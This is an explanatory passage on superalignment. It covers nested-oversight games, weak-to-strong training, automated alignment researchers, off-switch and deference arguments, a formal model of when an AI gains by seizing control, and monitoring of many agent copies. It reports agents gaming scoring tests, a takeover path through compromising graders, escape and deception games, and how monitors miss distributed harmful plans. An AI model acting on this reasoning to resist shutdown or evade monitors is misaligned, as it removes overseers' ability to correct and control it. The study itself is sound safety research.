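Engels and colleagues calculated how many steps give the best chance. The simplest case is one where an extra point of general ability is worth exactly one game point in both roles, so both slopes are 1. Suppose the gap in general ability is g points, and the chain divides it into n equal steps. Let d be the final target's lead over the first overseer in the game itself. The first system in the chain is g − g/n points weaker than the final target, so its lead over the overseer is d − g + g/n. After each step, both the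 overseer and the system it oversees are g/n points stronger, so the lead stays the same throughout. The chance that all n steps succeed is therefore:

(1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400))^(−n)

The table applies this formula to a general gap of 400 points. In the middle column, the final target also starts 400 points ahead in the game. In the last column, the game favours overseers enough that the first overseer and the final target start level.

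| Steps | Target starts 400 points ahead | Target starts level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

When the target starts 400 points ahead, extra steps lower the chance that oversight succeeds. With four steps, each overseer is 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time, so all four win only about 1.7% of the time. Smaller steps can't fix this, because in this game an overseer has no advantage over a target of the same general ability. Each overseer would still win at most half the time, so the chance of four wins in a row would be at most 1 in 16.

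An overseer has a 400-point advantage over a target of the same general ability. Crossing the gap in a single step uses up all of this advantage and leaves an even contest. With two steps, each overseer keeps a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time, so the chance that both win is about 58% (0.76²). Three or four steps would preserve more of the advantage at each step, but not enough to make up for the extra contests that overseers must win.

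In games that strongly favour the overseer, the best number of steps approaches g × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap g. Engels and colleagues found cases in which using the best number of steps raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. So a chain can only amplify an advantage that overseers already have.

They then applied the same method to the slopes they had measured in the four games, again for a 400-point gap:

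| Game | Effect of more ability on overseers | Effect of more ability on targets | Estimated success of the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Improve | No clear change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Improve quickly | Improve | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Improve slightly | Improve quickly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improve | No clear change | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate looks much better than the others, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, random play almost never succeeds. The estimated success rates fall as the gap widens. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with other dangerous technologies, for which the US government sets numerical limits. Aircraft must have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours, and nuclear reactors must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

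Yampolskiy's argument about duration applies here too, because developers keep building new systems. If they ran a new chain every six months, each chain had a 10% chance of failing, and any failure were permanent, the chance that people were still in control would fall to 50% in about 3.3 years. With Debate's estimated failure rate of 48.3%, that chance would fall to 50% after about one chain, or six months.

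### How far the numbers can be trusted

Engels and colleagues had pairs of models play single games, then calculated the results for these chains from the lines they had fitted, without running any chains. The most and least capable models in the experiments were only 274 points apart, so even the 400-point estimates go beyond the data. The models also dated from early 2025 or before and were far from superintelligent.

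The flat lines are especially hard to extrapolate. Debaters and escaping AIs didn't improve with general ability, which could mean that performance in these roles levels off early and even a superintelligence would do little better. But the three-stage model is flat at the bottom as well as the top. The tested AIs may have been too weak to play these roles well, in which case their successors might improve quickly after passing the threshold. The data fit both explanations, and the reassuring results for Debate depend on which is right.

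The games are also much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to act deceptively, rather than training a system that deceives for its own reasons. An AI that can write a good escape story may not be able to escape, and a real attacker could spread a hidden change across many files instead of hiding it in one short program. These simplifications bias the results in both directions, so the 9.4% can't be treated as a lower or upper bound.

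We don't know how many Elo points separate today's systems from a superintelligence, or whether the scale is still meaningful at that level. Suppose the gap were 4,000 points and developers crossed it in 23 steps of about 174 points. For the chain to have a 90% chance of success, each step would need a 99.5% chance. By the same formula, each overseer would need a game rating about 1,100 points higher than that of a target with the same general ability. In chess, that is roughly the difference between a grandmaster and an ordinary club player.

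A chain is also never more likely to succeed than its weakest step. If nine steps each have a 99% chance of success and a tenth has a 50% chance, the chain has a 46% chance. Making the other nine perfect would raise this only to 50%. Developers should therefore put most of their effort into the weakest step, but they may not know which one it is until they reach it.

The formula also assumes that a system becomes a trustworthy overseer once its own overseer has won, which none of the games tested. A judge who sees through a dishonest debater learns which answer is right, but this doesn't make the debater more honest. Developers would still have to train the debater on the judge's verdicts, and that training would have to give it good aims as well as better answers.

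### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong generalization experiments, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and see whether it learns to do better than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using small models to stand in for human overseers.

The experiment compares three models. A small model learns a task and then labels new examples, making some mistakes. A large model, the student, trains on those labels. A second copy of the large model trains on the correct answers, to show how well it could have done. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

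(student − weak teacher) / (large model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the copy. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

A student can do better than its teacher because it already learned a great deal from text before the experiment began. The labels mainly show it which task to do. If the teacher's mistakes are random, they contain no pattern for the student to learn, and the student can still learn the right rule from the correct labels. If the teacher keeps making the same kind of mistake, such as always approving long answers, the student may learn that mistake too.

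In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when it was rewarded for making confident predictions, which can help it overrule its teacher. Passing the supervision through models of intermediate size, a simple version of nested oversight, also improved results on some tasks. GPT-4 solved hard problems that its teacher had got wrong.

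No method worked in every setting. The students did particularly badly at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, and developers use this kind of prediction to train chatbots on human ratings. Burns and colleagues concluded that this training method may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later compared several ways of improving the results, and only the reward for confidence showed signs of helping consistently.

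In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li et al., 2026), weak models criticise a strong model's answers instead of labelling them. This is a less demanding task, because a critic can point out that an argument ignores one of the conditions without knowing the right answer. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the weak model alone got 40% right and the strong one 71.7%. When the strong model revised its answers using the weak model's comments, it got 75%. But this is only two more problems, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

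The gains were larger in a test of following instructions, where the strong model's score on a single attempt rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. Much of this gain may have come from getting a second try. When Jin and colleagues gave the strong model 16 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, it solved 77.8% of tasks without comments and 90.8% with them. It still solved 88.0% when they chose, where possible, comments that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. On graduate-level science questions, however, such comments eliminated the gain.

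Jin and colleagues also trained strong models on the weak critics' comments. Average accuracy on the science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round of training. The researchers kept only comments that led to correct answers, so the method relied on someone knowing those answers, which people overseeing a superintelligence often won't.

In all these experiments the student had no reason to resist its teacher. Jin and colleagues cite *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2025), which found strong models that behaved well on questions the weak teacher understood but remained misaligned on questions it didn't. An overseer could learn little about a model's behavior on the second kind of question from high scores on the first.

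### AI systems that do the research

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, and the student had 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

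The agents could submit as many answers as they liked for scoring, so they were partly optimising for the test. A fairer measure is how well their methods worked on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened results in coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system and found no significant improvement.

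The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, bypassing the teacher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, which they could recognise partly because they had the correct answers and understood the methods. They expect future methods to be harder to verify.

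By August, automated researchers had moved on to fixing specific faults in AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. The agents devised training methods for small open models and refined these methods for up to 48 hours, using several tests for each problem. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

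For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The comparison shows that a cheap, fast search works well when a test can score the results, but it is much weaker evidence of whose ideas are better.

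Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles one step of nested oversight. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (the two scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability). Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

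This is good evidence that a weaker model can help improve the behaviour of a slightly stronger one. But the early version of Opus had already received some training in good behaviour, and people chose the ten problems and supplied the audit. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would last through extended training on other tasks.

### Errors that pass from one overseer to the next

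A developer with no test for a problem can't tell automated researchers to fix it. Chen and colleagues warn that some problems may be new to the most advanced models, or too minor in earlier ones for anyone to have built a test. Existing checks already miss important faults. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as it later found.

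A missed fault could be worse in a chain of AI overseers, because the faulty system oversees the next one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which each AI agent helps align its successor. The plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about a third possibility, in which nobody is hostile but the research contains systematic errors that both humans and agents miss. People would then wrongly believe the work had succeeded and trust the next agent.

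The formula for nested oversight treats each step as a separate contest, so it leaves out dependence between steps. Suppose a chain has five steps, each with a 95% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chain succeeds 77% of the time. But if each overseer inherits some of its predecessor's blind spots, and the chance of success falls by two percentage points at every step, the chain succeeds 62% of the time. Dependence can also help. If one shared cause, such as a faulty test, accounted for every failure, the five steps would succeed or fail together, and the chain would succeed 95% of the time. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that links between steps could make errors grow or shrink, but they didn't measure which happens.

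*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger in systems that train on feedback from other models. With less independent evidence to correct them, the evaluators are more likely to share errors. The evaluators and the systems they train may also adapt to each other, so scores keep rising while performance on any independent measure stagnates or falls. Developers could guard against this by testing every new overseer on problems that have known answers and that no earlier overseer in the chain has graded. Like spot checks on an oracle, this would work only on problems that people can answer themselves.

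### Why small steps might be enough

The case for optimism is that people only need to oversee the first system in a chain, not the superintelligence at the end of it. They can check that first system thoroughly because it isn't much more capable than they are. Each system then oversees one only slightly more capable than itself, as Sonnet 5 did with the early version of Opus 4.8. If the gap between two models is too large, developers can train an intermediate one.

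Developers can also try again after a failure, provided they notice it before the system does permanent damage. The formula may therefore be too pessimistic, because it counts every failure as final. In the example of two steps with a 76% chance of success each, suppose developers notice half of the failures and repeat those steps with the same odds. Each step's chance of eventual success rises to about 86%, and the chain's rises from 58% to 75%. If developers noticed every failure, they would always succeed eventually. The chain's success therefore depends more on how many failures go unnoticed than on how often each step works the first time.

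Small steps take time, though. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Harder problems may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each test would take much longer. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment might improve more slowly than capability. If each of the 23 steps in the earlier example took a month, the chain would take almost two years, and the developer would have to finish checking each system before relying on it to oversee the next.

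## Relying on what the system wants

The methods covered so far work on a system from outside. Most of them weaken as the capability gap grows, and the ones that don't, such as checking a proof, cover only part of what people would want from a superintelligence. Many researchers therefore think a vastly superhuman system will be safe only if it wants to accept correction or cares about people.

The blogger Nicholas Decker disagreed in 2026, expecting alignment to go the way of aviation safety, where engineers fix each fault as they find it. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* answers with a parable in which demons enslave him. They are far stronger than he is but take hours over work that takes him a minute. They beat him for making mistakes and trying to escape, so he stops. The demons then plan to make millions of copies of him and his friends and give them enough strength to fight.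 The beatings have taught him what the demons punish, but he doesn't want to serve them any more than he did before.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Decker arrived in Hell with his own aims, while an AI gets its aims from training. Training might produce a real wish to serve, but it might also produce some other aim that leads to the same good behaviour as long as the overseer is in charge.

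Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of good motive that developers can try to give an AI. The first would make the system so good that nobody would ever want to stop it, but hardly anyone expects to achieve that on the first try. The second would make it corrigible, meaning that it lets people stop and change it because it accepts that its developers may have made mistakes.

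### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how a system could come to want an off switch. The system's only aim is to benefit a particular person, but it isn't sure what would benefit her. It has a plan, and it can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the plan and letting her either allow it or switch the system off.

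Suppose the system believes that the plan is worth +10 to her with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that she misjudges plans with probability e.

- Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, because she allows a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. This simplifies to 10(p − e).

Deferring beats acting when p − e is greater than 2p − 1, which means when e is below 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the chance that the system is wrong about its plan, it defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would make by trusting itself. (If the plan is more likely bad than good, the alternative is switching off, and deferring wins when e is below p.)

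| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Deferring to someone who never errs | Deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

A system that is 60% sure will therefore defer to a person who is wrong up to 40% of the time, while one that is 95% sure will defer only if the person is wrong no more than 5% of the time. The system's reason to defer weakens as it learns more, and a superintelligence would presumably learn a great deal.

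Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a system never gains by disabling its off switch if the person who can press it is perfectly rational, however good or bad the system believes its plan is. She would stop only bad plans, so the system loses nothing when she stops one. They also proved that a system with no doubt about what she wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

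In their model of an imperfect person, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. By their formula, someone who misjudges a plan worth plus or minus 10 about 12% of the time would misjudge one worth plus or minus 1 about 45% of the time, and one worth plus or minus 100 almost never. This would make deference strongest where people need it most. But the model assumes the person can see what is at stake, and a superhuman plan might be disastrous for reasons she can't follow, which would put her closer to the toddler's position.

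Designers can't solve this by making the system more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra doubt gave it more reason to wait for approval but made its choices worse, and the loss grew with the number of options it had.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different set-up, in which the person first communicates her preferences and the system estimates them from her message. When her reasoning is imperfect, the system leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. This result assumes that both sides know the system's starting beliefs, which is unlikely in practice.

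### When the system has learned enough

In the basic game, the system can learn what the person wants only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a system with other sources of information might disable its off switch, study what she wants, and then choose for itself.

With the same numbers, a system that disables the switch, finds out whether its plan is good, and acts only if it is can expect 10p, minus the value of the resources it uses to find out. Deferring is worth 10(p − e), so disabling the switch has the higher expected value whenever those resources are worth less than 10e. If the person errs 10% of the time, 10e is 1, and a superintelligence could probably find out using less than that.

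*Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into the main objection that Yudkowsky and MIRI make to relying on uncertainty. Once a system has learned everything it can about its target, it has no further reason to defer. Even before then, if it can foresee that it will later prefer to act alone, it has a reason to avoid being shut down.

This would be harmless if the system ended up wanting what people want. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with a system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It isn't sure of the colour, so people hope it will accept a shutdown and leave the choice to them. Instead it asks them, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The system was uncertain about human preferences and wanted to learn them, but its overall aim was wrong.

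A realistic mistake would be subtler, such as developers choosing a slightly wrong rule for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. The system needs such a rule because people often act against their own wishes. For example, a man who returns to a casino every night may want to gamble or may want help to stop. If the rule is slightly wrong, more evidence will make the system more confident in the wrong answer, and the off switch was meant to let people correct that kind of mistake.

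MIRI argues that making a system permanently uncertain about its aim would not keep it deferring to people. If no observation can settle the question, the system will weigh the remaining possibilities by their probabilities and pursue the best compromise, so it will behave as if its aim were fixed. Hiding the answer from the system doesn't help either. The system has a reason to defer only if it thinks people are good at pursuing the true aim, and if they are, it can learn the aim by watching them.

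Critics had objected that nobody knows how to build such a system. Stuart Russell, who helped write *The Off-Switch Game* and founded a centre at Berkeley that works on this approach, replied that this is true only of deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. He also argued that a rule for finding human values is progress even if it isn't the values themselves. A programmer can write a procedure that finds the square root of a trillion-digit number, and prove it correct, even though nobody could guess the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule is probably much simpler than a full list of human values, but answered that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the system will still resist people who try to switch it off.

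Russell also argued that the system would let people switch it off in the end, for the reasons in the original paper. In his argument, the system starts with broad beliefs about what people want and gradually narrows them. While those beliefs are still broad, a person reaching for the switch gives the system important information. But the calculation above suggests that this protection lasts only while the system can't learn the same thing more easily in another way.

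The disagreement is therefore about the starting beliefs and the learning rule. If the starting beliefs include what people really want and the rule can find it, the system ends up right about what they want, and people no longer need the switch. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can write such a rule, and nobody has proved one correct in the way Russell's square-root example requires. The system's uncertainty is still useful because it gives people a period in which they can correct it.

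### Doing what people mean

Developers could instead aim for a system that follows instructions sensibly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this intent alignment, meaning the AI is trying to do what you want it to do. According to Patel, the plan Christiano described in November 2026 is still to build a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it. If a health minister asked for shorter hospital waiting lists, a literal system might remove patients from the lists, while one that followed her intent would try to get them treated. Nobody would have to write down a full theory of human values, and people would still decide what to ask for.

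Some researchers think AI is already well on the way to this. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expected current methods to be enough. He points out that language models learn to understand human values well from their training text, and that developers can fail many times and learn each time. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

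But an AI can understand human values without acting on them, just as a con man can understand what his victims want and still defraud them. Whether a model acts on its understanding depends on later training, which is where Christiano sees the main problem. In lectures published as Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that current methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly.

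Zvi Mowshowitz explains how a modest aim, like getting a high score, could lead to a takeover. If a task is hard enough, taking control of the grading may be the easiest way to score well. The system might then have to compromise the company's other computers to avoid discovery, and extend its control further to protect what it had taken. He says this could stop if the system was satisfied once it had its score, if it decided the risk was too great, or if people noticed in time.

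Christiano expects that better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will work out how to align a superintelligence while AI research is speeding up. The plan therefore depends on automated alignment research, where missed errors could pass from one system to the next.

Researchers at the leading companies agree that this work is unfinished. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough.

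### Care instead of obedience

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2025 that people should stop trying to keep superintelligent systems submissive, because he thinks they will find ways around any restraint. The only case he knows of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it is a mother with her baby, so he wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct.

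Care would have an advantage over obedience as systems improve. A system that plans has a reason to keep its aims as they are, so one that cared about people would try to keep caring, much as most mothers would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their children. But a system with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare would protect that idea just as firmly, which would make the mistake hard to undo.

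The main objection is that nobody knows how to produce this care in a machine. Evolution took a very long time to produce it in mammals, and developers have no reliable way to check whether a system has it or only acts as if it does. In the comparison with a mother, the baby also has little control. It can get food and comfort by crying, but it can't choose where the family lives, and a good mother overrules a toddler who wants to play near a road. If people were in the toddler's position, a caring superintelligence would take the off switch away from them for their own good.

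Some people consider this outcome unacceptable even if the system is kind. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, discusses plans that amount to letting well-meaning AI systems take charge. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, rejects the idea. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also wants people to stay in control, by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping trustworthy systems ahead of untrustworthy ones. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path. Mowshowitz replies that the plan relies on gradual improvements to existing methods and on a limit to the speed of progress that nobody knows how to impose.

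### Making cooperation pay

A system can cooperate with people without sharing their aims if cooperation serves its own aims better than conflict. Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and capable AI systems would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. People have reason to switch the system off before it can take over, and the system has reason to disable people before they can switch it off.

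Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems basic legal rights, such as owning property, making contracts and suing. A system that can keep what it earns has something to lose from a war with humans, and each contract that both sides honor gives them a reason to make another. The proposal doesn't depend on solving how to give AI the right motives, and it could work with a system whose aims people find strange.

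The main objection is that trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking. A superintelligence might be able to do everything people do for it using very few resources. The courts that enforce its contracts would also depend on governments it could overpower, and property would give it resources for a fight. So a bargain is easiest to keep when the capability gap is small, and Hanson's argument from economics also works best in that case.

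### What raises and lowers the gain from fighting

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, expressed the system's choice as a formula. A system earns a reward of 1 in each period that it runs. While people control it, they switch it off permanently with probability s in each period. It can seize control by paying a one-off cost C and giving up that period's reward, and after that it runs forever. It values a reward one period away at γ times one received now. If γ is 0.99, a reward 69 periods away counts half as much as one today. The gain from seizing control is:

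γ/(1 − γ) − C − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

The last term is what the system expects from cooperating. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, so the system gains by fighting if it would lose less than about 49 periods' reward in the fight. A less patient system, with γ at 0.9, would fight only if it would lose less than about 3.7 periods' reward, even with a 10% chance of shutdown per period. With γ at 0.5, it would not fight even if it lost nothing by fighting and the chance of shutdown were 50%. This supports the idea of an oracle that cares only about its next answer, although a system this short-sighted may be useless for long projects.

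Saklakov also argues that if people know fighting wouldn't make the system worse off, they have a reason to switch it off first, so peace isn't stable. Peace can last only if fighting would make the system worse off and people can tell that it would.

The model assumes that any attempt to seize control succeeds. Relaxing this strong assumption changes the results a great deal. Suppose a failed attempt leads to permanent shutdown and every attempt carries a penalty of 1. With γ at 0.99, the system should try only if its chance of success is above the figure in the last column.

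| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Most it would pay for certain success | Chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 93% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 | 52% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 | 10% |

If a system is shut down often, it has little to lose by trying to escape, so it will accept worse odds of success. Developers who plan frequent shutdowns therefore need to make escape very unlikely, for example through containment. In the model, well-behaved and badly behaved systems are equally likely to be shut down, which makes it too pessimistic in one way. Real overseers would switch off a badly behaved system sooner, which gives systems a reason to behave well, at least where overseers can see them.

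The same formula gives the reward people would have to offer the system in a bargain. Suppose success is certain, fighting costs 1, and people give the system extra reward for as long as it cooperates. With a 1% chance of shutdown per period, they would have to raise its reward by about 95% to prevent a fight. With a 0.1% chance, about 8% would be enough. A believable promise not to switch the system off would therefore do more to prevent a fight than a large reward, but people who keep that promise lose their main means of correcting the system.

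Saklakov also assumes that waiting gains the system nothing, and acknowledges that a system whose strength grows over time would complicate the analysis. A system with a 30% chance of success today and a 95% chance next year could cooperate until next year, just as a loyal system would, and then attack.

He models an aligned system by making C enormous. He proves that such a system never fights, but this follows directly from that assumption. To check whether a real system would gain by fighting, people would have to work out its best plan in a world it can only partly observe, a problem that is PSPACE-complete in general. His claim that almost all misaligned systems would seek control relies on a theorem about reward functions drawn at random. Training doesn't pick aims at random, so developers can't use the theorem to estimate how often their methods would produce a system that wants to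 take over.

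## What changes when there are thousands of copies

A developer that has trained one very capable system will probably run thousands of copies of it, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) over 100 days, or 200 billion tokens a day. Processing a token in training takes roughly three times as much computing as processing one with the finished model, so after training the same chips can handle about 600 billion tokens a day. A copy that processes 100 tokens a second continuously handles 8.6 million a day, so the chips could run about 69,000 copies at once. A finished model writes one token at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently, but even if that cut the number by a factor of ten, nearly 7,000 copies could run.

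Developers already run thousands of AI agents at once. In August 2026, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at a time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* In his November lectures, Christiano argued that there could soon be billions of agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything.

### Copies, siblings and strangers

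How much large numbers help or hurt depends on what the systems have in common, and there are three cases:

- Copies of one model share all their learned numbers. They differ only in their instructions, in what they have read since they started, and by chance, because language models choose words partly at random.
- Different models from one developer, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, have different learned numbers but usually share training methods and much of their training text.
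- Models from different owners come from companies that compete with one another, but these models have also learned from much of the same public text.

Copies make some of an overseer's work easier. A thorough test of one copy is evidence about all of them, and a developer who finds a fault can correct it once for every copy, which no employer can do with 30,000 people. But copies also share weaknesses. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes traps that an attacker plants in a web page or database so that an AI agent reading the text treats it as an instruction. A trap that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

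Copies also become less alike as they work. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents come to differ in what they know and how they have adapted to earlier results. A test of a fresh copy is therefore weaker evidence about a copy that has been running for a month.

### More decisions than people can read

Suppose each of 30,000 agents makes one decision an hour that a person ought to review, or 720,000 decisions a day. A reviewer who handles 100 in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, and the company needs 7,200 reviewers at work every day. Doubling the number of copies would require another 7,200 reviewers, and hiring them takes much longer than starting the copies.

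One decision an hour per agent is probably far too low an estimate. Anthropic's systems analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour. Most were presumably trivial, such as opening a file, but reviewing them all at the same rate would take more than 320,000 people. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm its human reviewers.

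Developers could instead review a random 1% of the 720,000 decisions, which takes 72 people. Like spot checks on an oracle, this measures common faults well but misses most rare ones. If ten decisions a day are seriously harmful, the reviewers come across one about every ten days.

A random sample can also miss a plan that is spread over many copies. Suppose 100 copies each carry out one harmless-looking part of a harmful plan. A 1% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one part but only a 26% chance of including two or more. A reviewer would probably need to see several parts to notice that they belong together.

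The alternative is to have machines read everything and pass suspicious cases to people. If a monitor flags nine of the ten harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the same 72 reviewers would check about 7,200 alarms a day. They would still have to recognise the nine real cases, with about 800 false alarms for each one.

If a monitor misses one harmful decision a day, nobody reads that decision unless developers check what the monitor let through. A random 1% sample would include a missed decision only about once every 100 days, so developers would learn very slowly how much the monitor misses. They can learn faster by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches, but they can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

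Anthropic delegates most of its review in this way. According to Mint, an online monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about 21,000 actions, or roughly one in 47,000. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot.

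Ordinary users are delegating as well. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reported that from 14 August, Anthropic's coding assistant would by default use an automatic classifier to approve most actions for many subscribers, instead of asking their permission each time.

### Checkers that miss the same faults

Developers might use several monitors, hoping that one catches what another misses. If three monitors each miss 10% of faults independently, and one alarm is enough to stop an action, all three miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If the monitors are identical, they miss the same faults, so together they still miss 10%, the same as one monitor alone.

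Suppose instead that half of each checker's misses are shared. Then all three miss the same 5% of faults. Each checker also misses about 5% of faults on its own, but all three rarely miss the same fault this way, so the total that gets past all three is still about 5%. The table shows how many of 1,000 faults would get past every checker.

| Checkers | Independent misses | Half of misses shared | Identical misses |
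|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | Practically none | 50 | 100 |

When half the misses are shared, almost all the benefit of adding checkers comes from the second one, and a thousand more would not get the number of missed faults below 50. A different kind of checker would help much more, even if it missed more faults overall. One that missed 20% of faults but shared no blind spots with the others would catch 40 of the remaining 50.

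Copies of one model probably fall between the last two columns. They make mistakes on different occasions because of chance and different instructions, but none of them will recognise a fault that the model never learned to recognise.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Checkers built on models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

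Some of this agreement comes from bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and traced such agreement to flaws in the test. Several models could also get a difficult question wrong for unrelated reasons.

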